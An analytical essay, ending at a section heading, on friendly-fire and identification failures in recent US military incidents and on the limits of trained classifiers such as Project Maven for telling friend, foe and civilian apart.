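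Other sources of information were weaker than usual that night. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the first launch. An E-2D radar aircraft from the carrier was overhead, but its radar had problems. The *Gettysburg* had not helped plan the attack on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had written an air defence plan for the night, but the *Gettysburg*, as air defence commander, had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit.

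The ships had had little chance to learn one another's habits. The *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart while deployed together, and the cruiser sailed with the group on only seven of the last 45 days before the shootdown. It had arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December. A strike group official told investigators that the joint training before the deployment had been a list to get through, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake) on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16.

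### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

At 11:25, as the shooting began, a lawyer on the admiral's staff noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on what the strike group had until then labelled an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side. But for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, the duty officer with authority over the engagement, did not cancel it or order anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ also reports that the crew ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire, that there was confusion about what the ship was firing at, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

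The two launches came about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet. A crew that believes a contact is a cruise missile also has reason not to order a stop. If they are right, holding fire for a minute to check may let the missile hit the carrier, and the group had been under real attack that evening. But the radio call and the blue tracks were evidence that no Houthi missile could produce, and they justified at least a pause. The delay left the third Super Hornet in danger for longer than necessary.

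### The verdict on the captain and the repairs to the fleet

The investigators called the shootdown avoidable and held the ship's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, responsible. They wrote that his decision to fire was neither responsible nor prudent, and was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but added that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy had relieved Hodges of command in January 2025, about a month after the incident. It says it also disciplined others, but it deleted their names and punishments from the published report.

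The investigators also wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. This fits poorly with judging him on all the information that was available, because information can be on the ship without reaching him. Hawley objected to the proposed reprimand of a Patriot officer in 2003, arguing in part that hindsight made the right answer look obvious.

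The case against Hodges is stronger than the case against the tactical director in 2003, who had seconds to act and had been trained to trust the system. The faults on the *Gettysburg* had lasted for weeks, and the investigators held that Hodges, as captain, could have understood and reduced them. Hodges also knew that commanders had sent strike jets to defend the ships. The change had surprised him and he had called his superiors to object, so he had a particular reason to ask whether those jets had landed. His superiors share the blame. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he signed the report that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the group.

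After the shootdown, the Navy found that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems extended beyond the *Gettysburg* and other cruisers. A senior officer told TWZ and other reporters that it was "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy had identified faults in the Aegis software that put their crews at risk. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million on correcting these faults and had begun making 15 changes to combat training. It said then that the software work was still under way.

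The fleet-wide fault makes it harder to apportion blame. If other ships had the same faulty software and did not shoot down their own aircraft, the fault alone cannot explain the loss, and the crew's false beliefs and poor coordination matter more. But the *Gettysburg*'s crew were also relying on a system whose makers and owners had not discovered how it failed. Better training would have taught them to doubt a missing reply, but not how often replies went missing, because nobody in the Navy had measured that.

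### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait at about seven in the morning local time. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the loss to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Central Command promised to release more information from the investigation, but by early December 2026 it had published no finding on the cause.

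The phrase "air defenses" first suggested a ground battery, such as one of Kuwait's Patriots. Within two days, three people familiar with the initial reports had told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit three aircraft, according to TWZ's report on the incident (2026). In The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), a second official said the shooting came soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace.

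The physical evidence fits a fighter better than a ground battery. TWZ pointed out that one F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and that everybody survived, which suggests small warheads striking from behind. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has confirmed that the video is genuine, though Newdick thinks it is. The footage suggests a heat-seeking missile fired at close range. Such a missile gives off no radar signal, so the American crews may have had no warning.

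| Source | What it gives as the shooter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2 March | Kuwaiti air defences | Official, before the investigation |
| The Wall Street Journal, by 4 March | One Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Unnamed people who knew the initial reports |
| Newdick, 6 March | The F/A-18, at close range | Unconfirmed video and a former F/A-18 pilot |
| Sean Naylor, June | A Kuwaiti F/A-18, or Kuwaiti air defences | Unnamed sources, as two outlets relayed them |

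Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* relays the account of Naylor, an American national security reporter, that the F/A-18 was the shooter, and adds that the F-15Es were defending Kuwait against drones. Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026) repeats Naylor's report and keeps the official phrase. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether the Hornet or a Patriot fired, and quotes a serviceman who could not make sense of either the software's part or the crew's. The F/A-18 is the best-supported candidate, but the Journal and Naylor may have relied on the same people, so their reports may not be independent.

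It is harder to explain why the pilot fired three times. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. He could imagine a ground controller directing the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot then seeing what he expected to see, though he called even this nearly implausible. Newdick suggests that the pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, which also have two engines and two tail fins. There was some reason to expect Iranian aircraft, because a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that week. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 each made one pass and fired one missile, whereas this pilot followed three aircraft from behind in daylight. If he misidentified all three, he either made the same mistake each time or did not look again after the first.

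IFF should have stopped this, since both types of aircraft carry it, according to The Aviationist. If each F-15E independently had a one in ten chance of failing to answer, all three would fail only once in a thousand encounters. Three failures together make a shared cause more likely, such as a wrong key or a fault in the interrogator. It is also possible that nobody interrogated the aircraft. The published evidence does not show which of these happened.

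The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list for members of Congress, records the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and a fourth as destroyed over Iran in April. Friendly fire therefore caused three of the first four F-15E losses the United States suffered in the war. Four is a very small sample, but the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted this kind of proportion for wars in which American aircraft dominate the sky and the enemy shoots down few of them.

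### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz and "incorrect targeting"

On Friday 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed into the sea off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. An uncrewed vessel picked up the pilot, who was in good condition. That day President Trump said the jet might have been hit or malfunctioned. On Saturday, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that people familiar with the initial review thought another American fighter had brought the jet down, but the Air Force's chief of staff said it was too soon to confirm a cause.

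Pitas and Lang (2026) reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Central Command gave its first public explanation on Sunday. Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. A full investigation had begun.

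Central Command did not identify the other aircraft or establish that it had hit the F-16, and Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, also calls it unclear whether the F-16 was hit. The aircrew shot down by the *Gettysburg* ejected before the missile reached them, and a pilot who sees a missile turn towards him may do the same even if it then misses. It is also not public whether the other crew mistook the F-16 for a drone, selected the wrong track, or launched by accident. Only the first of these is clearly an identification error. Until the investigators report, the judgement that another American aircraft was responsible is preliminary and the mechanism is unknown. Caution is sensible because the first official account of the Iran Air shootdown was wrong about the airliner's speed, height and route.

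Central Command also changed its wording. It headed its March announcement "friendly fire incident", but in December it wrote of "incorrect targeting", a phrase Associated Press put in quotation marks in *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Cunningham's *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), on the conservative site Human Events, includes a defence of the change on the grounds that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire and that "we owe our warfighters the most accurate terminology".

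The new term is less precise than the old one, though the old one is odd and soldiers have complained about it for decades. A crew that bombs the wrong building or a civilian car has also targeted incorrectly, so the new term leaves out that the target was on the same side, which is what made the event friendly fire. It also implies that somebody chose a target, which an accidental launch would not involve. The wording could affect the statistics too. The Gulf War figures changed with the definition of friendly fire, and an incident that officials record under a broader heading will be harder to count.

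### Drones that got through

A defender can also fail to shoot at an enemy. In January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, and killed three soldiers as they slept. American officials blamed an Iran-backed militia. The following month The Washington Post reported that, according to an early military assessment, the defenders had probably never detected the drone because it flew too low. In the first days after the attack, officials had told reporters that the drone arrived at about the same time as a returning American one and that the defenders might have confused the two, which would have been an identification error.

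The second case came on 1 March 2026, the first full day of the war with Iran. Just before 10 a.m. an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, killing six American soldiers and wounding dozens. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed, a faster version of the propeller-driven drones that Russia has fired at Ukraine.

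The Army's report, which appeared in early December, is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages blank. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports its central finding, that neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone and that no alarm sounded. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. A loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9:38, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. Some heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the explosion, according to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026).

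The Army will not publish the technical details of how the drone escaped detection, The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reported. Geometry explains why any low-flying drone is hard to detect from the ground. The earth curves away beneath a radar beam, so an object close to the surface stays hidden until it is near. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which a radar can detect it is roughly

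d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar's antenna and h₂ the height of the object, both in metres. For an antenna 10 metres up and an object moving at 500 kilometres an hour, this gives:

| Height of the object | Greatest distance | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 31 km | just under 4 minutes |
| 50 metres | 42 km | 5 minutes |
| 500 metres | 105 km | under 13 minutes |

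Buildings, hills and echoes from the ground shorten these distances further. In the time that remains, the defenders have to detect the object, track it, decide whose it is and fire.

By the same arithmetic, a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour would have been more than 160 kilometres from the port when the loudspeaker sounded the "all clear", far beyond the horizon of a ground radar if it was flying low. The announcement may have accurately described what the screens showed at 9:38, but an empty screen could not rule out a drone that was still below the horizon. The error resembles the one on the *Gettysburg*. In both cases, people treated a missing signal as information about the sky when it partly reflected the limits of their equipment, though the *Gettysburg*'s crew inferred an enemy and the command that gave the "all clear" inferred safety.

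Both kinds of failure occurred in Kuwait within a day, with the F-15Es shot down about 21 hours after the drone struck. No published evidence supports the idea that the defenders fired too readily because they had just let a drone through. The usual trade-off between shooting friends and sparing enemies applies only to objects that somebody has detected, and the crew never had a track for the drone over Port Shuaiba. A lower threshold for firing would therefore not have helped against the drone, and would only have put more friendly aircraft at risk.

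Earlier detection or stronger shelter could have saved the soldiers, and the dispute over the report is mainly about shelter. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties and recommended no discipline. Planners had moved the unit out of a larger base to disperse possible targets, and intelligence reports had not rated the port a likely target. Soldiers who were there told The Associated Press that commanders had received warnings about how exposed the building was, and ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) describes survivors' accounts as sharply at odds with the Army's. One of the wounded, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an investigation by someone outside the Army.

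## Trained classifiers in target identification, 2017 to 2026

Armed forces now use trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples, to label what a sensor has picked up. The US military began its best-known effort of this kind, Project Maven, in 2017. Most of the aircraft and vehicles that crews have misidentified appeared on a screen or in a sight, so they are the kind of case classifiers are meant for. No software could have identified the drone that struck Port Shuaiba, because no sensor detected it.

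### Learning from labelled examples

Patriot's programmers wrote its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and a crew could type in narrower ones, whereas a trained classifier learns its criteria from data.

1. Developers choose a list of labels, such as tank, armoured carrier and truck, and people label thousands of example images. One algorithm may need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).
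2. The program turns each image into numbers and combines them, using millions of adjustable weights, into a raw score for each label.
3. It converts the raw scores into final scores that add up to 100 percent.
4. If the correct label did not get nearly all of the total, the program shifts its weights slightly so that this label would score higher next time. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.
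5. Developers test it on labelled images that it did not train on.

An engineer can't read a trained classifier's rule the way one could read Patriot's limits on speed and descent. To change the rule, developers usually need more examples and another round of training.

A trained classifier uses any feature that separates its training examples. If every tank in them stands on sand and every truck on asphalt, the ground helps to predict the label. A similar problem affects MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles that American defence researchers made in the 1990s. Classifiers label its ten types of vehicle with well over 95 percent accuracy, but the collectors recorded each vehicle at the same site for both the training and the test images. Other researchers later found that the ground around a vehicle partly revealed its type.

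### What the score means

Many classifiers calculate the final score like this:

score for a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ (the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels)

Take a clear picture of a tank, and a picture of a combine harvester, for which the classifier has no label.

| | Tank | Armoured carrier | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for the tank | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw scores for the harvester | 1 | −1 | −2 |
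| Final scores, the same for both | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The harvester's raw scores are all lower, which could have been a warning that it resembles none of the three, but the final scores depend only on the gaps between raw scores, and those are the same. The final scores must add up to 100 percent, so the classifier has to divide its confidence among the labels it was given. Developers can add a label for "none of these" or score each label separately, so that all can be low. Both help, but an object unlike anything in the training images can still get a high score.

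A score of 84 percent is a real probability only if 84 percent of the objects with that score are tanks. Developers can check this on test images, but the result applies only to similar images with a similar mix of vehicles. Suppose tanks, carriers and trucks were equally common in training, but on a real road one vehicle in a hundred is a tank and the rest are evenly divided between carriers and trucks. An object scoring 84 percent then has only about a 10 percent chance of being a tank.

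The viewing angle also affects accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at a slant. On images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, although its own scores implied 90 percent.

### The same tank in two armies

A classifier that recognises vehicle types very well may still fail to identify which side a vehicle belongs to. Suppose a friendly army and its enemy both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, as Ukraine and Russia do, and the friendly army also has German-made Leopard 2s. A classifier with three labels examines 200 vehicles. The table below, a confusion matrix, compares what the vehicles are with how the classifier labels them. The numbers are invented.

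| What the vehicle is | Labelled T-72 | Labelled Leopard 2 | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy T-72 (60) | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Friendly T-72 (40) | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Friendly Leopard 2 (50) | 4 | 45 | 1 |
| Civilian truck (50) | 1 | 1 | 48 |

The classifier gets the type right for 183 of the 200 vehicles, or 91.5 percent. Of the 95 vehicles it labels as T-72s, 95 percent are T-72s, but only 57 percent are enemy tanks. A crew that fired at all 95 would hit 54 enemy tanks, 40 friendly tanks and a civilian truck.

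Better recognition hardly helps. A perfect classifier would label exactly 100 vehicles T-72, and 60 of them would be hostile.

Developers could train a classifier on "friendly T-72" and "enemy T-72" as separate labels, but it can learn the difference only if the images show one. Russian crews painted a large Z on many vehicles in 2022, and Ukrainian crews used white crosses. Mud covers such marks, armies change them, and an enemy can copy them. The people labelling the training images may also have relied mainly on where a picture was taken to tell whose tank it showed, in which case the classifier might learn to recognise the place.

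### What Project Maven measured

Maven's first task was to find objects in drone video, and in 2017 its team sent algorithms to American special forces in Somalia. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the algorithms examined each frame separately, so the mark around an object flickered when they recognised it in one frame and missed it in the next. They also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The analysts started using them again with help from a Maven contractor, and during one live raid an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

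Published accuracy figures for Project Maven from those years seem to conflict, but they could both be true if they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. Suppose a program finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video and also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong. An analyst looking for a hidden gunman may accept that many false detections, but someone choosing what to bomb should not.

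Accuracy also dropped when the algorithms were used in new places. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Even a program that learned to label those tanks correctly would direct gunners to wrecks.

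The best direct comparison with people is also several years old. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Maven did worse than people in those tests, although a team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that a machine could not be worse than a human.

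His first claim is more plausible for some incidents than for others. In 1994, F-15 pilots mistook Black Hawks for Hinds, which have a different shape. A classifier trained on both types could have identified the helicopters correctly, but it could not have helped a crew tell a friendly T-72 from an enemy one.

More recent figures describe how much the military uses Maven, not how accurate it is. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government and runs part of Maven, says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no number. In 2025 the agency introduced a standard form for documenting its models and accredited two of them, one from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI*. The old accuracy percentages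 are still the latest in public, but they probably understate what current models can do, because image recognition in general has improved greatly since the early Maven tests.

### From a detection to a strike

Maven's video algorithms became part of the Maven Smart System, a larger product built by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, reports and other data on a single map. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the chain of command still had to approve a strike. It also found that the 18th Airborne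 Corps matched the most efficient artillery targeting in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That finding measures staffing and speed, not whether targets were identified correctly.

In 2022 the corps, using Maven, began passing what it called "points of interest" to Ukraine. It shared 267 on its busiest day. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

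The Maven Smart System helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users has doubled since January. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the same official's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Senior officials credited it with helping to choose priority targets and the weapons to use against them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). None of these officials has published how many of the targets were misidentified.

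### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and had relied on old intelligence. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, the school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, although satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its final findings by 26 November. Unnamed officials have told reporters that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded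 it in a system that was not connected to the main target database, and that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Other sources told CNN that the targeting platform did contain warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In March, former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had built the target list over decades, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. These accounts disagree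 about whether the software warned anyone, but none of them describes a classifier mistaking the school for a military building.

### Vehicles and aircraft

Aided target recognition is software in a vehicle or aircraft that points out probable targets to the crew and suggests what they are. In 2019 the US Army asked companies to help build such a system for ground vehicles, called ATLAS, meant to let crews find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster. But many of the gunners who hit friendly vehicles in 1991 had fired quickly at something they could not identify. A faster system would help prevent such mistakes only if it could also identify vehicles through dust and at long range, and its accuracy in those conditions depends on training with similar images.

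Recognising an aircraft's type helps tell friend from foe when the two sides fly different aircraft. If the Kuwaiti pilot who reportedly shot down three F-15Es in March 2026 mistook them for Iranian MiG-29s, a camera with a good classifier might have warned him. The Russian and Ukrainian air forces both fly MiG-29s, Su-25s and Su-27s, so an aircraft's type is little evidence of which side it is on.

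Militaries publish even less about how well such systems perform against drones. Counter-drone radars must detect small, slow objects, so they also detect birds. Classifiers can tell drones from birds by the drones' spinning rotors, which shift the frequency of radar waves as jet engine blades do. Other systems use cameras, or compare a drone's radio signals with a library of known models. Even a radar that is 99 percent accurate may raise about ten false alarms along with five real ones on a day when it tracks 1,000 birds and five drones.

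Officials first suspected that the defenders at Tower 22 mistook the attacking drone for an American one. None of these methods would have prevented that mistake, because none shows who launched a drone.

### Telling drones apart in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine constantly face the problem of telling their own drones from the enemy's. Both armies fly the same Chinese-made camera drones and build small attack drones from similar parts. An encrypted IFF set like those aircraft carry would cost far more than most of these drones, and the enemy could capture a set from any drone that fell behind its lines. So units mostly identify drones by other means.

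| Method | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of flights | Crews tell neighbouring units when, where and on what frequency they will fly, by radio, in chat groups or on a shared digital map | The message may not reach the soldier looking up, or the drone may return by another route |
| Intercepted video | A handheld receiver picks up unencrypted video from a nearby drone, and soldiers judge from the picture whose it is | Encrypted links, and drones that trail an optical fibre and send no radio signal |
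| Direction and behaviour | Soldiers treat a drone flying in from enemy lines as hostile | Friendly drones also fly home from there |
| Coded beacons | A small transmitter on the drone marks it as friendly | Every unit needs a receiver and the current codes |

These methods resemble ones armies tried in earlier wars. Giving notice of flights is a form of procedural identification, and keeping everyone informed remains a problem. The beacon, like the vehicle transponder that the US Army cancelled in 2001, is useful only when nearly everyone has one.

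Soldiers on both sides have described losing drones to their own infantry's rifles and, more often, to their own jammers. A jammer cuts off any drone on the jammed frequency, whoever is flying it, so units try to agree on times or frequencies at which they will not jam. Neither army publishes a count of these losses, and pilots often cannot tell friendly jamming from the enemy's.

The best-documented cases involve larger drones, and the shooters apparently knew what they were firing at, so these cases should not be counted as failed identification. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces shot down one of their own Bayraktar drones over Kyiv after losing control of it. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70, a large stealthy drone, which had flown over Ukrainian-held territory.

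Some attack drones now carry trained software that keeps them on course to a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. The software follows whatever the pilot selected, even if it is a friendly vehicle.

### Combining IFF, position reports and a classifier

Since a classifier seldom settles whose an object is, the obvious step is to combine its label with IFF replies and the positions that friendly units report. Engineers call this fusion. A computer converts the reports to a common time and map, correlates the tracks and then weighs the evidence. If the sources fail independently of one another, the calculation is simple:

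odds after = odds before × (how much likelier the evidence is from an enemy than from a friend)

The computer repeats the multiplication for each source. Suppose it also checks the 95 vehicles labelled T-72 in the earlier example against friendly position reports and removes every match. If no enemy vehicle is close enough to a friendly one to be removed by mistake, the result depends on how many friendly vehicles report their positions correctly.

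| Friends with a correct position report | Friends left among the "T-72s" | Enemy share of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 57% |
| Half | 20 | 72% |
| 90% | 4 | 92% |
| All | 0 | 98% |

With 90 percent of friends reporting their positions, a perfect classifier would raise the enemy share only from 92 to 94 percent, while complete reports would raise it to 98 percent even with the flawed classifier. An army trying to shoot fewer of its own tanks would therefore usually gain more by spending money on radios than on a better image model. The classifier is more valuable for finding vehicles and for separating tanks from trucks.

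The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, as it is when IFF backs up a non-cooperative sensor. Two classifiers trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a thesis by Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), sorts fusion methods by the kind of data problem they handle, such as imperfection, correlation or inconsistency. It also simulates how to divide the available time, leaving decisions to people in a low-stress scenario and automating them fully in a high-stress one.

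An identification system needs a rule for which source to trust when its sources conflict. If the classifier labels a tank as an enemy type but the tank returns a valid encrypted reply, the system should trust the reply, because a forged reply is much less likely than a wrong label or a friendly crew in a captured tank. A missing reply is weaker evidence and should not override the classifier's label.

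The civilian truck remains in every row of the table. The extra sources that protect friendly crews do not protect its driver, who depends entirely on the classifier and on whoever checks the label it assigns.

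## Which lessons carry over to AI target identification

A lesson from air defence may not hold for AI that picks out targets on the ground, such as a program that labels vehicles in satellite pictures. One of several differences is that IFF and position reports protect friendly crews, but a civilian truck driver has neither. The earlier cases suggest five lessons. Some apply more strongly to trained classifiers than to Patriot or Aegis, and others need rewording.

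### Where the comparison with air defence breaks

An encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend because only friends hold the key. An army could not give the key to every civilian without also giving it to the enemy. Published routes and civil transponders help identify airliners, but a family in a car has nothing comparable. Anyone can paint a red cross on an ambulance, so the emblem's reliability depends on law.

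A Patriot crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, while planners choosing a building to bomb often have hours or days. When these planners run short of time, it is usually because they have so many targets. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the 2026 war with Iran. Spending an hour checking each one would take 34 people working ten-hour shifts, a small staff for a campaign of that size. For some ground targets, such as a missile launcher about to drive away, planners have only minutes.

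An engineer could have worked out Patriot's mistakes in advance by reading its criteria for identifying targets, but nobody can do this with a classifier, so its failures are harder to predict. However, testers can run a classifier on thousands of stored images in an afternoon, which is far more than the number of aircraft they could fly past a Patriot battery.

Some cases that people connect with AI are not evidence about how classifiers behave. New Lines Magazine presented the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait as a warning about AI systems three days after it happened, but the best-supported account is that a pilot in a crewed fighter shot them down. The attack on the school in Minab apparently began with an outdated entry in a target database.

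### "Unknown" does not mean hostile

Crews have often treated a lack of identification as a sign of an enemy. An operator on the *Vincennes* labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing procedure. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply. In 2024 the crew of the *Gettysburg* mistook two jets marked "unknown" for cruise missiles.

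The best argument for the practice is that waiting can also be fatal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, the manual tells crews to assume the contact is an enemy. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes a hypothetical attack in which Chinese cruise missiles approach an American destroyer at three times the speed of sound. The captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime, so the ship launches its interceptors too late, and the missiles hit just as the interceptors begin to climb.

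A fixed rule to fire or to hold fire ignores what else the contact might be. The attack on USS *Stark* in 1987 killed 37 sailors, and Iran Air 655 carried 290 people. If a contact must be either a similar attacker or a similar airliner, firing saves lives on average only when the chance of an attacker is above 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or 89 percent. If the alternative is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 37), or about 5 percent. These calculations count every life equally, which no navy does, and a hit on an aircraft carrier could kill far more than 37 people. But with any such numbers, a crew needs much stronger evidence where airliners fly than where only fighters do.

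The lesson that an unidentified object is not necessarily hostile carries over, and it matters more with classifiers, because a classifier may force an unfamiliar object into one of its labels and the operator may never learn that the object was unknown. On the ground, no civilian can answer an identification challenge. Firing at an unidentified object may still be right when a missile is by far the most likely explanation. Commanders should decide beforehand when to do so, using estimates of how many friends fail to reply and how many civilians are nearby, because a crew with only seconds to decide will otherwise follow the label.

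### Using automation against a threat it was not built for

Patriot's automatic mode came from a system designed for nuclear war, and its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. Project Maven had a similar problem when its models were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines and their accuracy fell sharply.

Armies rarely fight the war they equipped for, and an imperfect system may be the only one they have. In 1991, Patriot crews had no other weapon against ballistic missiles in flight. A commander who insists on full retesting for each theatre might go without a useful defence for months.

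Adapting a system can take much less than that. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have typed in narrower criteria if someone had told them to. A unit can also run a system in a new place without permission to fire, and compare its labels with what the objects turn out to be. Patriot crews in Kuwait were close to doing this before the 2003 invasion, when they noticed false missile tracks on their screens.

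The lesson is stricter for a trained classifier, because new scenery matters as much as a new enemy. Snow or jungle can spoil its results even if the vehicles are the same. Retraining on local images helps, but it changes the classifier's rule in ways nobody can read, so earlier test results no longer guarantee its performance. For testers to be 95 percent confident that a classifier marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, it must classify about 3,000 independent examples of civilian vehicles without a mistake. A retrained version needs the same evidence again. Testers can reuse old images to check that nothing has got worse, but they need images from the new place to find out whether the classifier works there.

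### What a person adds by checking a machine

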